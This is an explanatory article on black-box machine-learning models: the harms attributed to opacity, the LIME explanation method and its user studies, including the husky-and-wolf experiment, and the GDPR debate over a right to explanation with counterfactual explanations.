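# The black-box problem in machine learning: four harms of models that users cannot understand, and whether explanation reduces them

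## What a black-box model is and where the list of four harms comes from

A black-box model is a machine-learning model whose users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the inputs lead to the outputs. In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing the rule. Banks use such rules to score loan applicants, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will offend again. The people who receive these scores often cannot check what they are based on.

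Critics commonly attribute four harms to models that users cannot understand: people leave good models unused, distrust them, follow models that are wrong, and fail to notice when a model repeats an unfair pattern from its data. The usual proposed remedy is explanation, which means telling a person why a model produced an output or what would change it. Whether explanation helps must be judged separately for each harm, because the harms differ in kind and two of them, distrusting good models and following wrong ones, are opposite problems.

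### From inputs to an output

A bank might score loan applicants on two inputs, income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds. The model multiplies income by 2 and subtracts 3 times the debt, and the bank lends if the result is at least 75. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 scores 45, so the bank refuses. The two multipliers are the model's weights, and here anyone can read them as reasons, because income raises the score and debt lowers it. With the same debt, an income of 45 would have been enough.

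Nobody at the bank need have chosen the 2 and the 3, because training finds them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, write the training of a standard model as a search for the weights $w$ that solve

$$\arg\min_{w}\ \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i) + \rho(w)$$

Here $x_i$ is the data on a past applicant, $y_i$ is what happened (the applicant repaid or did not), and $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's output. The function $\ell$ measures how far the outputs are from what happened across the past cases, and $\rho$ is a penalty on the weights, typically to keep them from growing too large. No term measures whether a person could understand the result. Developers choose the model's design and the setting in which it learns, but, as Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* notes, they typically do not set the individual weights.

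That hardly matters with two weights, but a neural network puts layers of intermediate units between the inputs and the output. Suppose one unit computes income minus four times debt and passes the result on only when it is above zero. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, the unit passes on 10, and every extra thousand of income adds 1. For an applicant with the same income and a debt of 10, the sum is −10, so the unit passes on nothing, and a raise of £5,000 would not change that. The weight on income is the same in both cases, but income contributes to the unit's output only for the first applicant. If twenty such units feed another twenty, with some weights positive and some negative, the effect of income on the final score depends on which units are passing something on, and that depends on everything else about the applicant.

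Wachter and colleagues trained a network of about this size, which they report as 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs. (By the usual count, three inputs and two layers of twenty units should give 521 weights, while three such layers would give 941. The difference doesn't affect the argument.) The leading networks of the time had more than ten million parameters, and large language models have since reached hundreds of billions. Wachter and colleagues contrast the size of such networks with an old finding from psychology that human working memory holds around seven items. They thought it unclear whether information that people could understand about the logic of a particular decision "can ever exist" for models like these.

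### Three sources of opacity

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the term "black box" both to models too complicated for a human to understand and to proprietary models. Its example of a proprietary model is one from an outside company that Google used in place of the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index during the California wildfires of 2018. A secret model may be as simple as the two-weight loan formula, but its simplicity doesn't help an applicant who has never seen it. Wachter and colleagues list firms' reasons for secrecy: trade secrets, the privacy of other people in the data, and the worry that applicants who know the rule will game it.

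A model doesn't have to be complex to be a black box. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell a case from Cathy O'Neil's work in which an evaluation system gave a teacher dramatically different ratings from one year to the next. The system relied only on students' test scores, and administrators who knew this could have trusted its ratings less.

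The remaining source of opacity is the user's lack of training. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which facts make which others more likely), while a layperson may be more comfortable with a short list of weighted factors. A model can therefore be a black box to the clerk who uses it even if the engineer who built it understands it. Wachter and colleagues cite Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* for all three difficulties: secrecy, complexity, and the trouble of conveying a model's logic to non-experts.

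Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. Publishing the formula ends secrecy but doesn't make ten million weights any easier to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to comprehend it, even if they can inspect every weight. A course in statistics might help a loan officer understand a short formula, but not a large network.

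Some scholars reject the claim that black-box software makes the logic of critical decisions inscrutable. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. The disagreement is partly about what a person has to understand. Someone can know what a lender built a model to do, what data went into it and how often it errs, without knowing why it gave one applicant a score of 45.

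### The four harms

The loan officer who works with the bank's score can go wrong, or be let down, in four ways.

- Under-use means ignoring or abandoning a model whose output would have improved the decision. The officer overrules a score that predicts defaults better than she does.
- Distrust means unwillingness to depend on the model. She writes on a questionnaire that she would not stake a decision on the score, whatever she then does with it.
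- Misuse means relying on the model where it is wrong or unfit for the task. She turns down a good applicant because of a low score that came from a mistyped income.
- Reproduction of bias means that a model repeats unfair patterns in its training data or in the quantity it predicts. The bank refused people from one district for years, trained its model on those refusals, and now sees low scores for the district without asking why.

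Under-use and misuse are opposite errors, as a table of the possible cases makes clear.

| | The person follows the model | The person rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-use |
| The model is wrong | Misuse | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose the model is right in 80 cases out of 100. An officer who always follows it rejects no good advice but accepts bad advice 20 times. An officer who always ignores it accepts no bad advice but rejects good advice 80 times. If an explanation, or anything else, only makes people follow the model more often, they will reject less good advice but accept more bad advice. To reduce both errors, it has to help them tell the model's good outputs from its bad ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that high accuracy can hide whether users are making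 this distinction, because a user who accepts everything from an accurate system performs well without judging anything.

The same review separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. Either can be high while the other is low. A job may require people to rely on a system they do not much trust, and people may place high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not provide the data needed for the table above.

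Low trust is not always a harm either; it is one only when the model deserves more trust. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* calls lack of trust a major issue for putting machine learning into practice and says it should be one, because training data are often flawed in unknown ways. In user studies reported in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), non-experts examined biased models through five visualization tools. The better they understood a model, the less they trusted it, largely because they had noticed its bias, which was a good reason to distrust it.

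The term "misuse" here follows older research on autopilots, alarms and other machinery, and does not imply bad intent as it does in ordinary English. Parasuraman and Riley, in their 1997 paper on how people use automation, distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underutilization. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, already used "under-use" and "disuse" as synonyms.

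Cases of both errors are easy to find with older automated systems. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting a navigation system that had lost its satellite signal, and the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If an alarm catches 99 percent of real faults and goes off wrongly in 1 percent of normal cases, and a fault occurs once in a thousand cases, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one. They will learn to ignore the alarm, even if they understand how it works. Parasuraman and Riley attribute monitoring failures to workload, to how reliable and consistent the automation is, and to how clearly it displays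 its state. Only the last of these is close to explanation. So two of the four harms are older than the black-box problem and have causes that explaining a model's reasoning would not address.

### Where the list comes from

The papers usually cited for the four harms are by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Wachter and colleagues. Neither paper presents the harms as a list or measures them in a deployed system.

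Ribeiro and colleagues, then at the University of Washington, come closest to the list on the harms that concern users. They write that people who do not trust a model or a prediction "will not use it", which links distrust to under-use. They also warn against misuse, saying that in medical diagnosis or terrorism detection nobody should act on a prediction "on blind faith", since the consequences may be catastrophic. They distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. But they assume the link from distrust to non-use rather than test it. For the claim that explanations raise acceptance, they cite earlier work on movie recommendations and automated aids, and their own experiments, with simulated users and recruited volunteers, test other things. They do not discuss discrimination against social groups. The flaws they worry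 about are spurious correlations, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not in the world, such as a patient's ID number that happens to track the diagnosis.

Wachter and colleagues are concerned with the applicant whom the bank refuses, rather than the officer reading the score. They want explanations to help that applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They say that trust is essential if society is to accept algorithmic decisions, and that gaps in transparency and accountability undermine it. Under-use and misuse hardly arise, however, because a refused applicant can't choose whether to follow the model. The paper is a surprising source for the claim that explanation helps with bias, because Wachter and colleagues think the best tools for uncovering systematic bias are probably large-scale statistical analyses, not explanations of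 individual decisions. Their demonstrations use two datasets and no human participants.

The citation "Wachter et al. 2017" is also ambiguous because it fits more than one paper. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt wrote one with Chris Russell, which proposes a kind of explanation and which Wortman Vaughan and Wallach date 2018. They wrote another with Luciano Floridi, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, which was published in 2017 and covers what European data-protection law requires. Babic and Cohen (2024) mean the Floridi paper when they cite "Wachter et al." in the *Minnesota Law Review*. A reader who follows the citation alone may find this legal argument, which has little to do with under-use or misuse.

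A passage by Wortman Vaughan and Wallach comes closest to the four-part list. They warn that people may "misunderstand, mistrust, or misuse" machine-learning systems and may fail to see their biases. The passage does not mention under-use, unless "mistrust" covers it. It also addresses a narrower cause than black boxes in general. Off-the-shelf tools let people with no experience of machine learning use it, so the opacity comes largely from lack of training. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach present the harms as a risk and do not estimate how often they occur.

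Bias has a clearer origin in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018). It describes how a model trained on past human decisions can absorb the prejudices in them, and how people may then mistake those prejudices for general rules because they lie deep inside the model. The list seems to combine under-use and misuse from the study of automation, the link between trust and use from Ribeiro and colleagues, and hidden bias from writing on discrimination.

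### Kinds of explanation

Some remedies explain a model, while others use a model that needs no separate explanation. Interpretable models, such as a points system that a decision maker can memorize, are simple enough for a person to follow directly. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach recall a project from the 1990s on predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers read through one rule-based model and found that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well, and the model did not account for that care. The researchers might not have noticed the error in a complex model.

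A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that someone runs after training, on a model too complex to read. The main kinds are these:

- A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output, for example sneezing and headache in favour of flu and absence of fatigue against it; LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, is one of the best known.
- A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.
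- An example-based explanation shows the person the training cases most similar to the present one, or those that most influenced the output.
- A concept-based explanation reports how sensitive the output is to some human idea, such as whether an object in a photograph is striped.

Most of these are local, covering one prediction, though some methods fit a simpler global model to imitate the complex one everywhere.

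Researchers disagree about whether to use interpretable models or to explain black-box models after the fact. Ribeiro and colleagues hold that interpretable models sacrifice flexibility, accuracy or efficiency, and that a model with five to ten features is inadequate for text. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach respond that simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones on many tasks, including some in criminal justice and healthcare. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects to post-hoc explanation itself. It argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, the model would already be interpretable, so any post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that nearly always reproduces the model's outputs may use entirely different features.

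That complaint is about faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) put it more mildly in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, comparing simplified models of this kind to Newtonian physics, which works well within its range but misleads anyone who does not know where that range ends. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model. They ask only that it be faithful to how the model behaves on cases similar to the one being explained.

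## The first experiments: Ribeiro et al. 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations that work for any model and are accurate for inputs close to a single case. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), does not use the model's internal workings. It alters the case in many small ways, records how the output changes, and summarizes those changes as a short list of weights. They then tested whether these lists help users judge a model, in three experiments with simulated users and three with people.

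### How LIME explains one prediction

One of their models sorts messages from two internet discussion groups, one on Christianity and one on atheism. LIME explains the model's output for a single message in five steps.

1. Divide the message into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. The model itself may work from quite different inputs, such as strings of numbers that stand for words.
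2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random set of parts switched off. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy missing one word counts for more than a copy missing nearly all of them.
5. Fit a linear model that uses only a few of the parts and predicts the recorded scores from which parts are present. Its weights are the explanation.

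In symbols, the explanation $\xi(x)$ of a case $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \Pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, and $f(x)$ is the probability it gives to one class, such as "atheism". $G$ is the family of simple models allowed as explanations, and $g$ is one of them. $\Pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complex $g$ is. Like the formula for training a model, this one adds a penalty to an error, but here the penalty keeps the explanation short enough to read.

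For linear explanations the error term is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr)^2, \qquad k_i = \Pi_x(z_i) = e^{-D(x,\,z_i)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$N$ is the number of altered copies. Each copy $z_i$ has a row $z_i'$ of ones and zeros that records which parts it keeps, and a weight $k_i$ for its closeness to the original. $D$ measures the distance between the two, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ parts and infinite otherwise, so $K$ is a hard limit on the length of the list. Finding the best $K$ parts exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fit the weights of $g$ by ordinary least squares.

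Take an invented message that contains the words "Posting" and "God", and suppose the model gives these scores for "atheism":

| Words kept | Score for "atheism" |
|---|---|
| "Posting" and "God" | 0.90 |
| "God" only | 0.45 |
| "Posting" only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.43 |

Deleting "Posting" lowers the score by 0.45, whether or not "God" is present. Deleting "God" lowers it by 0.02. The fitted model is therefore 0.43, plus 0.45 if "Posting" is present, plus 0.02 if "God" is present. It reproduces all four scores exactly. A reader can see that something is wrong, because "Posting" comes from the email header and has nothing to do with religion.

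The published formula for $g$ has no constant, but the constant 0.43 matters here. Without it, and with all copies counted equally, the best fit gives "Posting" a weight of 0.74 and "God" a weight of 0.31, which greatly overstates the effect of "God".

Closeness made no difference in this example because one straight-line rule fitted every copy. If the score without either word were 0.10 instead, no linear rule would fit all four scores. The word weights would then be about 0.62 for "Posting" and 0.19 for "God" if the copies counted equally, but they would return to 0.45 and 0.02 if the copy missing both words counted for almost nothing. The choice of $\sigma$ can therefore decide whether "God" looks important. Sokol and Flach (2020) give the default width in the LIME code as 0.25 in *LIMEtree*. With that setting and the distance they use for images, a copy that keeps nine tenths of the patches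 gets a weight of 0.98, one that keeps half gets 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth gets 0.02.

They also found a case where LIME's weights were misleading even though the procedure ran as intended. A neural network labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 percent, and LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The probability was 77 percent with only the first patch visible and 81 percent with both. The second patch therefore added only 4 points, although its weight suggested 30, because neighbouring patches carry much the same information and a linear model can't express that.

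People use LIME mainly because it needs only the model's outputs. It takes time, though, because the model has to run on every copy. Ribeiro and colleagues report about three seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes for Google's Inception, an image-recognition network. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can give different lists. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite this documented instability.

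### Choosing which cases to show

A person learns little about the model as a whole from an explanation of one message, and nobody will read a thousand explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure that picks a small number of cases for a person to inspect. This number is called the budget $B$.

It starts from a table $W$ with one row for each case and one column for each word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of the weight that word $j$ received in the explanation of case $i$, ignoring its sign. The importance of a word over all cases is

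$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

A set of cases "covers" a word if the word appears in the explanation of at least one case. The value of the set is the total importance of the words it covers, with each word counted only once.

Suppose the explanation of the first of three messages gives "Posting" a weight of 0.40 and "Host" 0.16, the second gives them 0.41 and 0.09, and the third gives "Keith" 0.36. The importances are 0.9 for "Posting", 0.5 for "Host" and 0.6 for "Keith". With a budget of two messages, the procedure first picks the first message, worth 1.4. It then picks the third, which adds 0.6, over the second, which would add nothing.

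Finding the best set of cases is computationally hard in general, but a procedure that adds whichever case increases the set's value most at each step is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. The procedure works for text, where the same word recurs across messages. Ribeiro and colleagues left images to later work because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

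### Experiments with simulated users

The simulated experiments used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, which models classified as positive or negative. The experiments compared LIME with three other ways of choosing words. Parzen approximates the whole model and picks the words to which the approximation is most sensitive. Greedy deletes the most influential words until the prediction flips. The third method picks words at random.

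Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful to the model. They trained two kinds of simple model that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. This is good evidence that LIME works on models that a person could read without it. The test couldn't use the complex models for which people need LIME, because nobody knows which words those models rely on.

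The next test was about single predictions. The experimenters labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. Simulated users saw only the explanations and had to judge which predictions were trustworthy. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, is high only if they accept most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the others. They scored 92 to 97 with LIME, depending on the model and the reviews, 82 to 94 with Parzen, 45 to 58 with greedy, and about 14 with random words.

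In the last simulation, the user had to choose the better of two models. The experimenters added ten meaningless features to the data. In the training data, each feature appeared in 10 percent of one class and 20 percent of the other, so a model could learn to use it to predict the class. In the final test data, it appeared in 10 percent of both classes, so it no longer helped. The experimenters collected pairs of models whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percent on the data available to the user but by at least 5 percent on the final test. Over 800 runs, LIME combined with the picking procedure identified the better model most often, especially when the user saw only a few cases.

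The simulations assume that a user recognises every bad feature shown in an explanation, as the program that stood in for a person did. They therefore measure whether LIME reveals bad features, but not whether a person would recognise them. The human studies test this only with features that are easy to recognise.

### Crowd workers and the discussion groups

The first two human studies used the messages about Christianity and atheism, a standard benchmark with a known defect. The word "Posting" appears in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those are from the atheism group. Ribeiro said in a 2016 episode of the Data Skeptic podcast, *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, that the name of one frequent writer, Keith, appears in 12 percent of the atheism messages and none of the Christianity messages. A model that learns to associate "Keith" with atheism does well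 on this data but badly elsewhere.

To measure how badly misleading features hurt a classifier's accuracy on new text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. They trained one classifier on the original messages and another on a copy with many of those features removed by hand.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
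| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who chose by accuracy on held-out messages, the usual measure, would pick the wrong classifier. That classifier labels 57.3 percent of the web pages correctly, not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, since the two classes are the same size.

Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, then compared the two classifiers. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six messages, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people each. The explanations came from either LIME or greedy, and the messages were either chosen by the picking procedure or drawn at random. Ribeiro told Data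 Skeptic that 89 percent of users chose correctly, and Singh's lecture slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, give the same figure for LIME with picked messages.

The slides compare that figure with guessing, which would give 50 percent. No group judged the classifiers from the messages and predictions alone, so the experiment does not show exactly how much the explanations helped. They probably helped a lot, since according to Ribeiro the two classifiers usually gave the same prediction for different reasons, and a person without explanations would have had little basis for judging between them. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same data and still missed its serious problems. But the greedy explanations did well too, so the result supports showing people the influential words more than it supports LIME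 itself.

In the second study, crowd workers repaired the worse classifier. Each worker read ten messages with up to ten highlighted words and clicked on the words that the model should not use. The experimenters deleted those words and retrained the model. Ten people did this in the first round. In the second round, five new people worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers. In the third, five more worked on each of the resulting fifty, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

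According to Ribeiro's interview with Data Skeptic, accuracy on the web pages rose from about 57 percent to about 72 percent. His own cleaning, done with a script and without LIME, had reached 69 percent. The workers had never seen the web pages. They also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the roughly 200 words removed when the picking procedure chose the messages, 174 had each been selected by at least half of the workers.

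This is the most practical result in the paper, because people used the explanations to make a measurable improvement to the model. The comparison is again weak, since nobody tried deleting words from a plain list of the most common ones, which might also have exposed "Posting" and "Host". People can also make this kind of repair only when the fault lies in words that plainly don't belong. If a model misreads a relevant word, deleting it also removes the useful evidence it carries.

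### The husky and the wolf

The paper's best-known experiment, the husky study, was based on a story that teachers of machine learning like to tell. In the story, an army contractor builds a system to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It works perfectly in testing but fails in use because the photographs with tanks had all been taken at one time of day. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that he didn't know how true the story was, but that the study was an attempt to replicate it.

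Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The subjects were 27 graduate students with training in machine learning (one version of the paper adds professors). They first saw ten photographs with the model's predictions and no explanations. The model was right about eight and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The experimenters asked whether the subjects trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. The subjects then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which greyed out everything except the patches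 that most influenced the prediction, and answered again. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each subject had named snow or the background as a feature the model might be using.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The numbers are small, but chance is not the main worry. If nobody moved from distrust to trust, seven people changed their minds in the same direction, which would happen about once in 64 times if both directions were equally likely. The number who named snow rose by even more.

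A more serious problem is that every subject saw the explanations. Each person looked at the ten photographs twice and answered the same questions both times. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look with no explanation at all, especially as 12 had noticed it on the first. Being asked again whether they trusted the model was also a hint that they shouldn't.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reran the task with the missing comparison groups. They assigned 242 online participants to eight groups. Six groups each saw explanations from a different attribution method, one saw none, and one saw dummy explanations that marked the eye-catching parts of a picture regardless of the model. Participants then had to predict the model's answers for new photographs shown without explanations, rather than say whether they trusted it. This is a stricter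 test of understanding, because a person who has only become suspicious will not do well at it.

After three rounds of training, people without explanations predicted the model's output correctly 62.9 percent of the time, and people with dummy explanations 61.4 percent. With Grad-CAM, the best of the six methods, they reached 84.1 percent. Three of the six methods did significantly better than no explanation. LIME was not tested, but one of the successful three, Occlusion, also works by covering parts of the image and measuring how the score changes. These results support the husky study's central claim that highlighting the background helps people discover that a model relies on it.

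The husky result may not extend to other kinds of flaw. When Colin and colleagues gave people a network that often confused two species of fox, none of the six explanation methods they tested helped people predict its answers. They suggest that these methods show which part of an image a model relies on, but not which features of that part matter. The location was enough in the husky experiment because people could easily recognise the highlighted patch as snow. But if a method highlights a fox's ear, people still can't tell whether the network responded to its shape, size or colour.

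LIME may also have trouble isolating snow. Sokol and Flach point out that LIME hides a patch by painting it in its own average colour, which changes very little if the patch was already nearly uniform, as backgrounds often are. A patch of snow would therefore still look like snow after LIME had hidden it. The explanation in the paper still picked out the background, but the method could understate the influence of such a background in other photographs.

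### A success that lowered trust

The explanations in the husky study made people trust the model less, which was the right outcome because the model was bad. The study therefore can't support the common claim that explanation makes people trust models, and it has no bearing on people who leave good models unused. Of the four harms, it concerns misuse, and only the first step towards it, because the subjects said whether they trusted a model but never had to act on its predictions.

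The study also could not separate good judgement from general suspicion. Someone who distrusts every model after seeing a picture full of grey patches would also have distrusted this one, which was the desired answer. A second group with a sound classifier would have shown whether explanations lower trust only in models that deserve less of it. The choice between the two text classifiers is better in this respect, because distrusting both doesn't help anyone pick the better one. After the explanations, only two people failed to name the snow but three still trusted the model, so at least one knew about the snow and trusted the model anyway.

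"We set up models that we know are untrustworthy," Ribeiro told Data Skeptic, and the experiments checked whether people could figure that out. He didn't know how to measure whether people trusted a model that deserved it, except by having them use it or pay for it. He still expected explanations to help in that case, though none of the experiments tested this. He said a doctor who hears only that a patient has a 90 percent chance of needing surgery will do nothing, but is much more likely to act after seeing the symptoms behind the figure.

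One example in the paper suggests that explanations could make misuse worse. Inception looked at a picture of a dog apparently playing an acoustic guitar and gave "electric guitar" the highest probability, 0.32, against 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, which the two instruments share. Ribeiro and colleagues write that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its top answer is wrong, because the mistake is a reasonable one. That trust may be fair for the model as a whole, but a plausible reason for a wrong output can mislead a person who has to decide whether to accept this particular answer. Later experiments on reliance measured how often this happens.

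The human studies also used only flaws that the experimenters had planted or already knew about, and that anyone could recognise once they saw them. It takes no expertise, for example, to know that an email header is not a religious argument. In the interview Ribeiro doubted that LIME would help with genome data, where people have little intuition about what a model should use. He was more hopeful about racial bias in policing because, he said, people know it when they see it. That may be true if the explanation lists a suspect's race, but it is less likely if it lists a postcode, which a reader may take for a sensible reason. Later researchers tested whether such explanations reveal flaws that nobody has pointed out in advance, but *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its many variants, finds that user studies still follow no standard procedure.

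## The legal argument: Wachter et al. 2017 and the court rulings since

Wachter and colleagues wrote about people affected by a model's output, such as an applicant whom a bank rejects because of her score. They asked what the bank must tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. When they wrote, lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a "right to explanation". Wachter and colleagues concluded that it does not, but proposed a kind of explanation that companies could give anyway. The EU's highest court has since disagreed with them about the law but accepted something close to their proposal.

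### Four barriers to a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision, but the article does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

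Wachter and colleagues saw four barriers to a right to explanation that would reveal how a model works:

- **No binding right.** The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71. Recitals are passages in a law's preamble that help courts interpret it but impose no duties themselves.
- **Narrow scope.** Even a binding right would cover only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have serious effects. A bank might avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal.
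- **Technical difficulty.** Explaining how a complex model reached a decision is hard, and the result may mean little to the person who receives it.
- **Competing interests.** Companies have their own reasons for keeping models secret, such as protecting trade secrets.

The most disputed claim was that no binding right to an explanation existed. Articles 13, 14 and 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for them. The quoted phrase could mean a general account of how a lender scores applicants, or the reasons for refusing one of them.

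Wachter and colleagues argued that the law requires only a general account of how a system works. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company collects the data or soon afterwards, before there is any decision to explain. Article 12 describes the information as an overview of "intended processing" and lets companies use standard icons, which could hardly convey the reasons for one person's decision. People can make a request under Article 15 at any time, including after a decision, but it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, so they took it to promise the same information. They also cited guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, which called for companies to describe the consequences of processing rather than explain a particular decision. The drafting history supported their reading too, because the European Parliament had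 proposed a right to an explanation in the binding text and the final version left it out.

This reading makes the right to contest hard to use. An applicant who knows only that a lender considers income and debt can't tell why it rejected her. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people exercise their rights. Wachter and colleagues agreed that reasons would help someone contest a decision, but they found no link between the two in the GDPR's text. Articles 13 to 15 refer to specific paragraphs of Article 22 but omit the one that contains the right to contest, and Wachter and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate.

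### What a refused applicant can do with an explanation

Whatever the law requires, Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. They argued that a loan applicant can do all this without knowing how the model works inside, as long as she knows which facts about her would have had to be different for the bank to lend. A counterfactual explanation gives her this information: "The bank refused you because your income is £30,000. If it had been £40,000, the bank would have lent."

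From this she learns that income mattered and how far short she fell. She can also use it to look for errors. The GDPR lets her correct inaccurate data, but Wachter and colleagues point out that a company need not tell her which records most influenced a decision, so she might have to check tens of thousands of items. With the counterfactual, she knows to check her income, and if she actually earns £42,000, she has grounds to contest the refusal.

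She can also judge whether to reapply after a pay rise, but only if the bank is still using the same model then. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could freeze the model for that person, or promise by contract to give her the result she wants if she meets the stated terms within a set period.

A counterfactual explanation describes what a model's decision depends on, which may differ from what matters in the world. Wachter and colleagues take the idea from the philosophy of knowledge, where a fact can explain a belief if the person would not hold the belief had the fact been different. In their example, someone believes a person is more trustworthy because he or she is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, although it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a bank can truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed its decision, even if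 income is a poor guide to who repays.

### How to find the smallest change

A company trains a model by searching for weights that fit past cases. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and searches for a new set of inputs instead. Wachter and colleagues write this search as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the applicant's real data, $x'$ is the altered version, $y'$ is the output she wants, and $d$ measures the distance between $x_i$ and $x'$. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing $y'$. In practice, the company solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

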